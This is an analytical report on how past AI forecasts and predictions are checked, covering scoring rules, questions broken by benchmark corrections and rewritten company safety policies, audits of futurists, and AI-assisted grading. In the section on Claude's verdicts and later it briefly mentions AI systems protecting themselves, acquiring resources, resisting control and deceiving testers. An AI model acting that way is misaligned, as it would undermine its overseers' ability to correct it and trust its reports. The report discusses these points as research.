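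average Brier score = (*m* − *o*)² + variance of the forecasts

Suppose half the group says 10%, the other half says 90%, and the event doesn't happen. The average forecast of 50% scores 0.25, but the forecasters' own scores average 0.41.

Forecasts of AI risk often vary widely. *Prediction Thread*, a LessWrong post, asked how different factors would affect the chance that AGI causes an extinction-level catastrophe. *Results Prediction Thread About How Different Factors Affect* reports answers from 1–2% to 98–99% on some questions, and about half of all the predictions were below 10% or above 90%. For an AI built only to answer questions, the median was 28% and the average 30%. Those two figures are a useful summary of opinion, but they can't show who forecast well.

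Sometimes a checker can still work out a result. The spreadsheet records 47 forecasts, with a combined probability of 55%, on whether LessWrong would add a button for embedding predictions before July 2021. According to a comment under Ought's launch announcement, LessWrong added the button, but only after the deadline. The combined forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.30.

### Other platforms

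*Fatebook* introduces a forecasting tool that it calls in many ways a successor to PredictionBook, a site for personal forecasts that was then more than 11 years old. It says PredictionBook users can import their questions and scores, but this doesn't help people who have lost interest or forgotten their accounts. PredictionBook also made checking harder while people were using it. One alignment researcher blamed its "clunky" results for a delay in publishing a review of a research programme's predictions.

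Foretold was an open-source site that stored its forecasts in a database, according to *Introducing Foretold.io*. Others can rebuild such a site from its code, but the copy won't contain the original forecasts unless someone also published the database, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

A platform that stays online can also break the programs that checkers use. When Metaculus rewrote its website, it changed the format in which outside programs receive its questions and moved the resolution criteria to a different place in the data. It let users test the new format before the switch, but a checker returning years later with an old program would still have to repair it.

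### The persuasion question

A forecast can stay online after the measure it refers to no longer exists. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion risk rating from medium to high by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its risk framework in April, so the question ended without an outcome.

Annulling it was reasonable, but there were other options. A strict resolver could have said No, because OpenAI did not raise the rating by the deadline. The 40% forecast would then have a Brier score of 0.16. Another option was to score only the part of the year before the removal. If the risk of a rise was the same every month, a 40% chance over the year implies

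1 − 0.60^(3.5/12) ≈ 0.14

or 14% by the middle of April, for a Brier score of 0.02. The respondents never said that the risk was spread evenly, though, so this would score them on a forecast they had not made.

The choice changes how accurate the group appears. If the persuasion question had resolved No, the median forecasts' average score on the risk ratings would have improved from 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, to 0.23, slightly better.

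The LessWrong thread for 2025 had almost the same question as the AI Digest survey, on whether OpenAI would reach "High" for persuasion. It attracted 30 forecasts, ranging from 3% to 85%, with a median of 25%. habryka had warned that some questions would be loosely worded and said he would use his best judgement to resolve them. He could therefore reasonably resolve this one as No, even though the AI Digest survey had annulled its version.

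The LessWrong page shows who gave each probability but not when, and the post sets no closing date. Somebody who answered in May 2025 could have known that the category was gone. A checker would have to get the dates from LessWrong's database before comparing these forecasts with the survey's.

### Corrected and retired benchmarks

When a benchmark turns out to be faulty, people may have to reconsider forecasts they have already scored. The median AI Digest forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that bad questions explained the gap, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at about 5–10%.

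In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI had checked 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The survey's 88% and the 85% in *AI 2027* are both higher.

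This wasn't a strict ceiling. Between them, the many models Epoch AI had run solved 87% of the problems, and OpenAI's audit found that models had been trained on some of the problems, which could help them pass even a flawed test. The forecasts of the score were still too high, but the audit makes the miss weaker evidence that the forecasters overestimated progress in coding.

If companies stop reporting scores on a discredited benchmark while a forecast is still open, the best published score may stay the same even as models improve. A question about the best score at the end of the year would then resolve to an outdated figure, even though nobody had changed its wording.

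Checking a forecast about FrontierMath requires deciding which version of the benchmark counts. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected set that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4, the hardest part, now has 43 problems, down from 50. The 2025 forecast of 40%, which nearly matched the result of 40.7%, was about the old version.

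Forecasts about whether a score will pass a threshold are especially sensitive to such corrections. On LessWrong, 57 people gave a median probability of 65% that the best FrontierMath score would reach 50% in 2025. The result was 40.7%, so the answer is No. But an error in the answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. If the corrections turned a net 22% of the flawed problems from failures into successes, the same model would have scored about 50%. The question should still not be reopened, because the forecasters were predicting the score people would see at the time. But a researcher studying whether they had understood AI's mathematical ability should prefer the corrected test.

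METR also revises its time horizon estimates. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 320 minutes. In March, METR fixed a modelling problem, which lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). A full 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's estimate to 256 minutes, so a forecast that some model would reach five hours (300 minutes) by January could have changed from right to wrong.

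The January estimates had the time horizon doubling every 89 days. At that rate, the largest correction is equivalent to

89 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 29 days

of progress. This matters a lot for a forecast that is due within weeks and very little for one about 2030. Long-range forecasts face a different difficulty, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To resolve a forecast about a 100-hour horizon, METR would need harder tasks, and forecasters can't know in advance how those will affect the estimates.

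Results can change even after an audit is published. Epoch AI called the survey's 60% forecast for OSWorld fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. It later corrected that score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

### Rewritten safety policies

Company risk levels are less stable than benchmarks because the company both writes the definition and decides whether its models meet it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, so a question about whether that would happen by the end of 2026 can already be answered. But Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so what happened to the question on persuasion could also happen to questions about other categories in 2027.

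Question writers also need to define what counts as reaching a level. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. That could mean the model had dangerous abilities, or only that OpenAI could not rule them out. The LessWrong thread had a similar question on whether Anthropic would "declare having reached ASL-3", the third of its AI Safety Levels, in 2025. The median of 26 forecasts was 50%. If a company applies a level's safeguards before deciding whether the model needs them, people could disagree about whether it has declared reaching that level.

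Sometimes the level stays the same but its consequences change. Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise in the version that took effect in February. Suppose somebody forecast in 2025 that Anthropic would pause within two years. The new policy makes a pause less likely without making the models safer. The question should still stand, because the forecaster had to judge the chance that the company would abandon its promise. But if the question resolved No, that would no longer show that the safeguards had been adequate.

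For this reason, a question about danger should not depend only on a company's label. The persuasion question could have included a test of how often a model changed people's minds, which a resolver could still have used after OpenAI removed the category. Such a test would be more expensive and might not match OpenAI's definition of "high".

### The tests for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus has kept its question on "weakly general AI" open for years without replacing the tests. A single system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot contest. It must score at least as well as 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The fourth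 test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which requires working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to.

The question was still open in October 2026, with a median forecast of September 2027, although AI systems had already won Olympiad gold and far exceeded the mathematics that the SAT requires. Even so, Metaculus may have been right to wait. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who try to expose the machine. For example, a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon, and a commercial chatbot might give itself away by refusing with a lecture on safety.

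A capable model might also fail on a technicality. Companies train on huge amounts of text and seldom publish a full list of it, so it would be hard to show that a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. No company needs its chatbot to play Montezuma's Revenge or pass for human. Somebody still has to run all the tests on the same system, so the Metaculus date is partly a forecast of when that will happen.

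The error could also run in the other direction. All four tests are short compared with most jobs, so a system could pass them and still be unable to manage a project for a month. Some forecasters may also ignore the tests and give the date when they expect AGI by their own definition, and Metaculus can't tell from the date alone whether they did.

The problem also affects other questions, such as the Metaculus question on whether the control problem will be solved before weak AGI. If paperwork or a lack of interest delays the official arrival of weak AGI, researchers have more time to produce a solution that counts, even if equally capable systems are already in use.

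A wording mistake can matter as much as an outdated test. *AGI Predictions* originally asked when world GDP growth would double, so a rise from 0.5% to 1% a year would have counted. It was meant to ask when GDP itself would double. Because people had already answered, the post kept the original questions and added corrected ones beside them. This is better than editing the originals, which would have attached people's old probabilities to an event they had not considered.

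Organizations also change their names. One question in the public spreadsheet is whether the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence will have given up on "friendly AI" in favor of fail-safe mechanisms by 2030. The combined probability from ten forecasts was 31%. The institute is now called MIRI. A resolver could easily accept the new name, but would have more trouble deciding whether MIRI's later research counts as friendly AI.

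### What if one person decides?

One question in the 2022 tournament didn't rely on a fixed test. Forecasters estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters put it at 1% and the experts at 9%.

Unlike the Metaculus tests, Bostrom can take account of developments that nobody foresaw in 2022. But forecasters have to predict him as well as AI. Suppose an expert gave AGI a 15% chance of existing by 2030, thought Bostrom would affirm it 60% of the time if it did, and was sure he wouldn't otherwise. The probability of a Yes would be

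0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

The experts' 9% doesn't necessarily mean that they gave AGI a 9% chance. If Bostrom says yes, the Brier scores will be 0.83 for the experts and 0.98 for the superforecasters. If he dies, declines to answer or decides that "AGI" is no longer a useful term, the scores will depend on what the tournament's organisers do.

The LessWrong thread asked whether a user called Thane Ruthenis would believe at the end of 2025 that AI had reached a plateau at about the level of GPT-4. Its wording makes clear that the outcome is one person's opinion, while the Bostrom question is easier to mistake for a question about whether AGI exists.

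### Ways to protect a forecast

The remedies already in use cover different losses.

| Remedy | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Archived copy | A mirror of *AGI Predictions* | Forecasts stored on another server |
| Version number | FrontierMath v2 | Whether anyone will keep testing models on the old version |
| Fallback criteria | Accepting a test equivalent to the Loebner contest | Changes that the question writer did not foresee |
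| Named judge or panel | Bostrom, or the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Death, departure or a change of mind |
| Data export | Elicit's downloadable forecasts | Data that nobody downloaded, or later edits to the file |

Fallback criteria would probably have allowed the persuasion question to be resolved. For example, the last published rating could have decided the result if OpenAI removed the category. Respondents would then have known to lower their forecasts to account for the chance of removal. But the question would have become partly about whether OpenAI kept the category, so a No would have been weak evidence of how persuasive its models had become by December.

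A panel is safer than one judge because it can continue when a member leaves. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its own panel how likely it is that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Few of the present members will be alive by then. The institute can recruit replacements, but they may understand AGI differently, so a forecast about the panel also depends on whom the institute recruits. A written definition limits this drift but also reduces the flexibility that makes human judges useful.

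Exporting forecasts takes little effort, but an export is useful only if people make it early, store it off the platform and include the right data. The spreadsheet's averages don't show who was right, and a list of names without dates doesn't show who already knew the answer. Elicit's own records, which included every change to every forecast, would have shown both. Anyone could have downloaded the public records while the site was running, and two people who did so independently could have compared their copies to check for changes.

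## Who has audited past AI predictions, and do the auditors agree?

Two people can check the same prediction and reach opposite verdicts, even when its original wording and date are preserved. The clearest disagreement is about futurists, who make predictions about the distant future, mostly about technology. Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was that people are bad at predicting the distant future, so he commissioned Arb Research to check some old predictions. He concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that the record was neither brilliant nor hopeless. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked a different group and found that every futurist he could score had done badly.

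### Two audits of futurists

Arb scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky picked them because people often call them the "Big Three", and because they are famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb used only their non-fiction, collecting about a third of it, searching it for predictions and paying contractors to help grade them. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky's totals cover predictions about events at least 30 years ahead.

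| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the higher percentages and found Asimov impressive, Heinlein bad, and Clarke somewhere in between. Arb reached a similar verdict, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" (Leech 2022, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance report*).

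Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions before reading anyone else's grades. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil as 7% accurate (4 of 59 predictions), the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score. To find out what better forecasters do differently, Luu added some people he remembered as accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets. Luu concluded that the accurate people knew their subjects deeply and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. He acknowledged that choosing the accurate people from memory could have biased this comparison.

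### Why their numbers differ

Part of the gap is probably real, because Luu and Arb studied different people. Luu accepts that Arb's three writers would beat his futurists even under stricter grading. If every ambiguous prediction counts as a miss, the three were right 37% of the time. Luu would have to throw out about four-fifths of Arb's "right" verdicts as unscorable to bring that down to 10%.

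Luu would have thrown out some of the predictions that Arb credited. One was a statement that computers "may well" be used to foster human creativity, which Luu thought nobody could prove wrong. Another was a string of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting, in which Luu found no prediction.

Karnofsky's strictest category contains only predictions that were difficult, concerned technology and had a definite date. Just 25 of the 458 predictions qualified, of which 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous. Even counting the ambiguous ones as wrong, 44% were right, so the writers did no worse when they were more specific. But the sample is small, and Arb's graders judged difficulty with hindsight.

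The treatment of partly correct predictions can also change a score by about ten points, even when the verdicts stay the same. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Its score is 48% if only correct forecasts count and 57% if partly correct ones get half credit. Under Karnofsky's rule, which leaves out partly correct forecasts, it would be 59%. Auditors must also decide what counts as one prediction. Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes splitting 65 expert predictions about AI and law in 2025 into 141 separate claims. An expert who made one mistake in a long, detailed prediction could get credit for several correct claims under this method and no credit under a stricter one.

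Kurzweil is the only futurist both Karnofsky and Luu discuss, and his scores vary widely. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, credited him with 86%. Luu gave him 7%, using the list that Diamandis had cited. Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade 172 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers gave only 30% "true" or "weakly true" ratings.

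Armstrong later repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions about 2019. Karnofsky reports that false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, but he still called Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine" because he thought it contained notable hits. Luu objected that the volunteers had chosen which predictions to rate, so totaling their ratings gives extra weight to the predictions rated most often. He instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and found that only 3 of 105 rounded to "true".

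Luu is right about the weighting, but his alternative is severe. If seven of ten raters call a prediction true and three call it weakly false, the average is 1.9, which rounds to "weakly true", so his rule doesn't count the prediction as true even though most raters did. He acknowledged that an auditor could reasonably use the median or the most common rating.

### What should an auditor compare a hit rate with?

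Karnofsky admits that there is no clear line between a fine record and a bad one. For example, Caplan won all 23 of his bets, but he mostly bet against people who had made extreme claims, and once gave odds of 100 to 1, so his perfect record is less surprising than it sounds. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, and a few successes like that may be worth more than a long list of safe bets.

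Arb tried to allow for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. These ratings are open to argument too. One of Clarke's predictions was about people doing business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. Arb downgraded it to a 3, but Karnofsky thought it was more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions still rated 4.

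A hit rate also leaves out how confident the forecaster was. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a famous book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who researched futurists' records for Open Philanthropy, read the authors as being 90–95% confident and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky, his colleague, thought 45% was respectable for interesting predictions. Both can be right. With a hit rate of 45%, a forecaster who says 90% every time gets an average Brier score of

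0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

while one who says 45% every time gets 0.25. The predictions are the same, and only the stated confidence differs.

Auditors can settle some disagreements by checking the original text. Arb offered $5 for each cell of its data that it updated after a reader's objection. One reader challenged its verdict on Heinlein's claim that a giant radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb changed its verdict from right to ambiguous, but the reader still considered the claim clearly wrong. The same reader thought Arb was too harsh on Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb kept its verdict of wrong because Heinlein had imagined an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon in the surrounding text, so he must have meant travel for ordinary people. An auditor who saw only the sentence containing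 the claim would probably have marked it right.

### Claude's verdicts on early AI safety texts

Arb's and Luu's audits mostly covered other technologies. In August 2026 Muehlhauser ran one closer to AI safety. The Hugging Face break-in had reminded him of what safety researchers had been predicting since the 2000s or earlier, and he wanted to know how prescient they had been. He gave several early documents to Anthropic's Claude models and asked of each, roughly, "How accurate or prescient does the document seem?" and which claims were most clearly false or badly calibrated. He then told the model to check its findings using a set of red-teaming instructions, but says he did not otherwise steer the assessments.

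| Document | Muehlhauser's summary of Claude's verdict |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's paper on AI and global risk, drafted in 2006 | Mostly right about the problem, mostly wrong about the technology |
| Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, 2008 | Some of the drives have appeared, in AI systems unlike the ones he expected |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, drafted in 2013 | Mostly right about the problem, mostly wrong about the technology |
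| A 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei | Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient person there |

Muehlhauser said he had not vetted the assessments, so for now they are only a model's opinion. They are also too vague to score. "The problem" in Yudkowsky's paper could mean that AI systems will pursue unintended goals, that they will resist control or that they will kill everyone, and the events of 2026 are evidence for some of these claims but not all. Omohundro argued that very different AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. If "some" of these tendencies have appeared, readers need to know which ones, how often they appeared and whether anyone deliberately prompted them.

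A model can do well at finding the passages where an author makes a claim and checking whether a described event has happened. Judging how surprising the claim was at the time is much harder, because the model already has information about the Hugging Face break-in and can easily read that event into a vague sentence from 2006. Human auditors have the same problem, but a model has probably also been trained on years of praise and criticism of these texts. Hiding the authors' names would help little, since a model trained on a famous text can often recognise it.

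Muehlhauser could test for some of this by running the same prompt on sceptical papers from the same years. If Claude also found the sceptics "mostly right" about something important, its praise for Yudkowsky and Bostrom would mean less. He could also use models from several companies, because Amodei, who took part in the 2013 conversation, now runs the company that makes Claude. There is no sign that this affected the verdict, but comparing models would help readers check.

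One small experiment compares a model's grades with people's. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave OpenAI models a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to extract his predictions and score them with Arb's rubric. Arb had found 14 predictions. The model found 15, including 10 of Arb's, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. It was generally harsher than Arb. Spicer adjusted the prompt several times to bring the scores closer together, so the 7 matches overstate how often the two would agree if they worked independently. Even full agreement would not show that either was right, because a model and a person can misread a text in the same way.

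The number of predictions identified also depended on the model. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 in the same article on different runs, even on settings meant to keep its answers stable. A newer model, o1, found between 12 and 17. An author's hit rate could change from one run to the next because the model had divided the text differently.

### The AI Forecast Ledger

Some auditors combine checks by AI models with a public record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Each entry has a short rubric, links to archived sources and a history of changes. For at least some verdicts, the site also reports whether two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, agree. On 4 September 2026 it listed 11 claims and had settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. The 11 claims concern jobs, coding, mathematics, Turing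 tests and the arrival of human-level AI, and none is about alignment.

The Ledger agrees with Taylor that Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code was wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but the Ledger tests whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023, so AI had clearly not displaced them. But software could outperform radiologists at reading scans without replacing them, since hospitals may still need people to take responsibility, talk to patients or handle unusual cases. The Ledger added the claim in June 2026, years after the deadline, so the growth in jobs was already known when it set this test.

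For its only hit, the Ledger credits Yudkowsky with predicting Olympiad gold by 2025, but he had only put the chance at 16% or more in his bet with Christiano. Without that hit, the Ledger's score would fall from one in five to zero in four. A column for probabilities would have prevented the mistake.

Second opinions from DeepSeek and Grok are useful if they catch errors in the evidence. But if the models check only whether the evidence meets the rubric, they can agree on every verdict even when the rubric tests the wrong claim. The archived sources are therefore the Ledger's best feature, because they let readers compare the original words with the rubric.

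The list of claims has also changed. The AI Forecast Ledger's 15 August issue listed 12 forecasts, also with 5 settled, so the number still open had dropped from seven to six by September without another verdict. Removing a claim can improve or worsen a forecaster's record, so a ledger should keep removed claims visible and give the reason for removal. The site's front page lists accounts on X and Bluesky but doesn't name a person or organisation, so readers can't identify the operator from that page. Although they can check the evidence, they can't check whether the operator has an interest in whose claims appear.

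AI Forecast Ledger collects new evidence in *The Wire* (2026), a daily news log that links stories to the claims they might affect. Some links are weak. A report that Sam Altman avoids using OpenAI's coding tool appears under the claim about AI writing 90% of code, but one executive's habits are almost no evidence of how much code AI writes.

### How accurately can software resolve questions?

Predictions are easier to grade when someone has written precise criteria in advance. Bosse and colleagues tested this case with their 1,499 machine-written questions, none of which had to be reinterpreted decades later. At 13 minutes per question, a person would have needed about 325 hours to resolve them all.

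Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question by searching the web. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then acted as a tiebreaker. Compared with a human expert on 100 randomly chosen questions, the system made four errors. It got one Yes and one No wrong, and it gave answers to two questions that it should have annulled. The researchers' estimate of the error rate starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which has the effect of adding one error and one success to the sample:

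(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%

The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, so the system might make one error in 60 questions or one in 10.

The system's clearest weakness was annulment. It caught only one of the three cases in the expert's sample. Across the whole set it annulled only 5 questions, while the researchers' estimated rate of 3.9% implies about 58. All five annulments came from the Opus tiebreaker, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Using several copies of one model does not fully solve the problem. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other less often than with the third, whose instructions differed, so they may also have shared more mistakes.

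The agents had trouble with websites where they had to fill in a form or search a database, and with finding specific figures in long PDFs. They also struggled to confirm that an obscure event had not happened. If the United States attacked Greenland, the news would be everywhere, so a lack of news is good evidence for No. It is much weaker evidence when the question is about a few additions to a sanctions list. Many safety questions are also about events that might go unreported. For example, an AI company might discover that a model had deceived its testers and never publish the finding, and an agent searching the web would then wrongly resolve the question No.

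When an event is rare, even a small error rate can also make many of the reported cases false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions about serious AI incidents should resolve Yes, and the software resolves all of those correctly but wrongly resolves 1% of the others as Yes. It would report about 20 incidents, half of them false. A forecaster who gave 1% to one of the false ones would get a Brier score of 0.98 on that question instead of 0.0001. A person could check every Yes in an afternoon, but finding any incidents the software had missed would mean checking the other 980 questions.

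The 4.9% figure may not apply to AI safety. The questions were mostly about regulation, economics, diplomacy, court cases and other news, and none of their 12 topic groups was about AI safety. All the questions were due within three months, so web pages had little time to disappear.

### Has an audit changed anyone's decision?

None of these auditors reports that a funder, an AI company or a government changed a decision because of the results, though one could have done so without saying so publicly. Spicer said one of his greatest uncertainties was whether anyone would find such results valuable.

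Karnofsky comes closest, because he helped run a funder and used Arb's audit to argue about what people should pay attention to. But he used it to defend a view he already held. He thought his "most important century" hypothesis was worth taking seriously even if nobody knew whether today's AI forecasts were more like Asimov's or Heinlein's. Luu accused him of repeatedly rounding the evidence up in his own favour. Karnofsky could have made the audit a harder test by saying in advance what result would change his mind. He could have said, for example, that Open Philanthropy would rely less on long-range forecasts if the writers got under 20% of their difficult predictions right. They got 25 of 62 right (40%), excluding ambiguous ones, so he could have kept his view with a better reason.

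Funders have paid for better tools as well as audits. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supported the work by Bosse and colleagues. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that the main challenge may be working out how to use forecasts rather than making them accurate.

Preseen has a commercial use for audits. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the company is trying to score news pundits' track records to decide which of them to include in its forecasts. Preseen can find out within months whether listening to the higher-scoring pundits makes its forecasts more accurate, while a funder with a hundred-year hypothesis can't check it that quickly.

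## How much do checked forecasts tell us about safety claims that have not come due?

A funder who can't wait a hundred years to check forecasts of catastrophe could give more weight to those from people whose near-term forecasts came true. This works only if enough near-term questions have resolved to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, and if skill on those questions carries over to forecasting catastrophe.

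### How many questions does it take?

Suppose two people forecast the same event, and the first says 70% while the second says 90%. If the event doesn't happen, the first gave 30% to the actual outcome and the second gave 10%, so the result favours the first by 3 to 1. If the event does happen, the result favours the second by 9 to 7. A checker can multiply these odds across independent questions to see whose probabilities fit the results better.

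The logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two log scores. If such events truly happen 70% of the time, the first forecaster gains on average

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.15

points per question. Odds of 20 to 1 need a lead of ln(20) ≈ 3.0 points, which takes about 20 questions. Luck still matters at that stage. After 20 questions, the first forecaster has a 58% chance of leading by at least 20 to 1, and the overconfident one has an 11% chance of being ahead.

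The number rises quickly when the two forecasters are closer together.

| Second forecaster says | Average gain per question for the one who says 70% | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.32 | 9 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 20 |
| 80% | 0.028 | About 110 |
| 75% | 0.006 | About 470 |

The AI Digest survey had only three resolved questions with a yes-or-no answer, so it could expose only very large differences in skill.

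### Four AI results with one cause

These numbers assume that the questions are independent, and AI questions seldom are. If every pair of *n* questions has a correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions for measuring how often such events happen. At a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions are worth about four, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than five.

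The four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament show how much this can matter. The experts gave the actual results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, the combined odds would be

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

to 1 in the experts' favour. But if the surge in large language models drove all four, they amount to a single result and the odds are only about 2 to 4 to 1, which is probably nearer the truth. These four are also the results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted from a set of 38 on which the two groups were about equally accurate.

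Odds of 65 to 1 in favor of the group with the higher estimate would less than double an estimate of extinction. Someone who trusted both groups equally might average their median estimates for 2100, 3% and 0.38%, and get 1.7%. Weighting the groups at 65 to 1 raises the average to 3.0%, and odds between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 raise it to between 2.1% and 2.5%.

This calculation also depends on the generous assumption that people who forecast test scores well will forecast extinction equally well. To forecast extinction, they have to judge what goals AI systems will have and whether people could stop those systems, and mathematics scores provide little evidence about either.

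### Are accurate forecasters more worried about AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute used the tournament to test whether short-run accuracy was related to views of long-run risk. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each kind of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

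Neither superforecasters who think the risk is tiny nor worried experts can claim that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with them, or cite the 38 questions as a reason for others to agree.

The institute measured only whether accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. Nobody can know yet whether their estimates were better, so the result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for judging that risk. Accurate forecasters could be spread evenly between high and low estimates because the evidence about catastrophe is poor, or because skill at short-run questions doesn't help people judge its likelihood.

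The test could also have missed a real relationship. Accuracy on 38 questions is partly luck, which weakens any correlation with it:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in accuracy due to skill)

If that share were 30%, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14, just below the roughly 0.15 needed for statistical significance with 169 participants. Many of the questions were about hydrogen prices, carbon capture or nuclear weapons, and someone can be good at forecasting those without understanding AI.

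The next large group of tournament questions, which resolves in 2030, includes the date of the first publicly known advanced AI and the labour force participation rate in wealthy countries. These questions should be more relevant than those about test scores. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk.

### A century without a catastrophe

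Waiting for the catastrophe itself would be even less informative. In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023, a group of people concerned about AI gave a median 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A group of sceptics gave 0.12%. If the century ends without one, the result favours the sceptics by

(1 − 0.0012) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 1.25

to 1. Someone who began by thinking each group equally likely to be right would end the century giving the sceptics a 56% chance. If the same two forecasts applied to every century, it would take more than 13 quiet centuries to reach 20 to 1.

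A shorter quiet period is even weaker evidence. If the 20% risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, ten quiet years favour the sceptics by only 1.03 to 1. The concerned group would probably expect less than an even share of the risk to fall in the first ten years, before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, which would make a quiet decade weaker evidence still.

The study counted as a catastrophe either human extinction or a collapse of the economy or population that lasts at least a million years. Such an event would favour the concerned group by about 167 to 1, although extinction would leave no one to update on it.

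### Looking for crux questions

The two groups therefore tried to find earlier events that would change their minds. Each group had 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, and the institute found them through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

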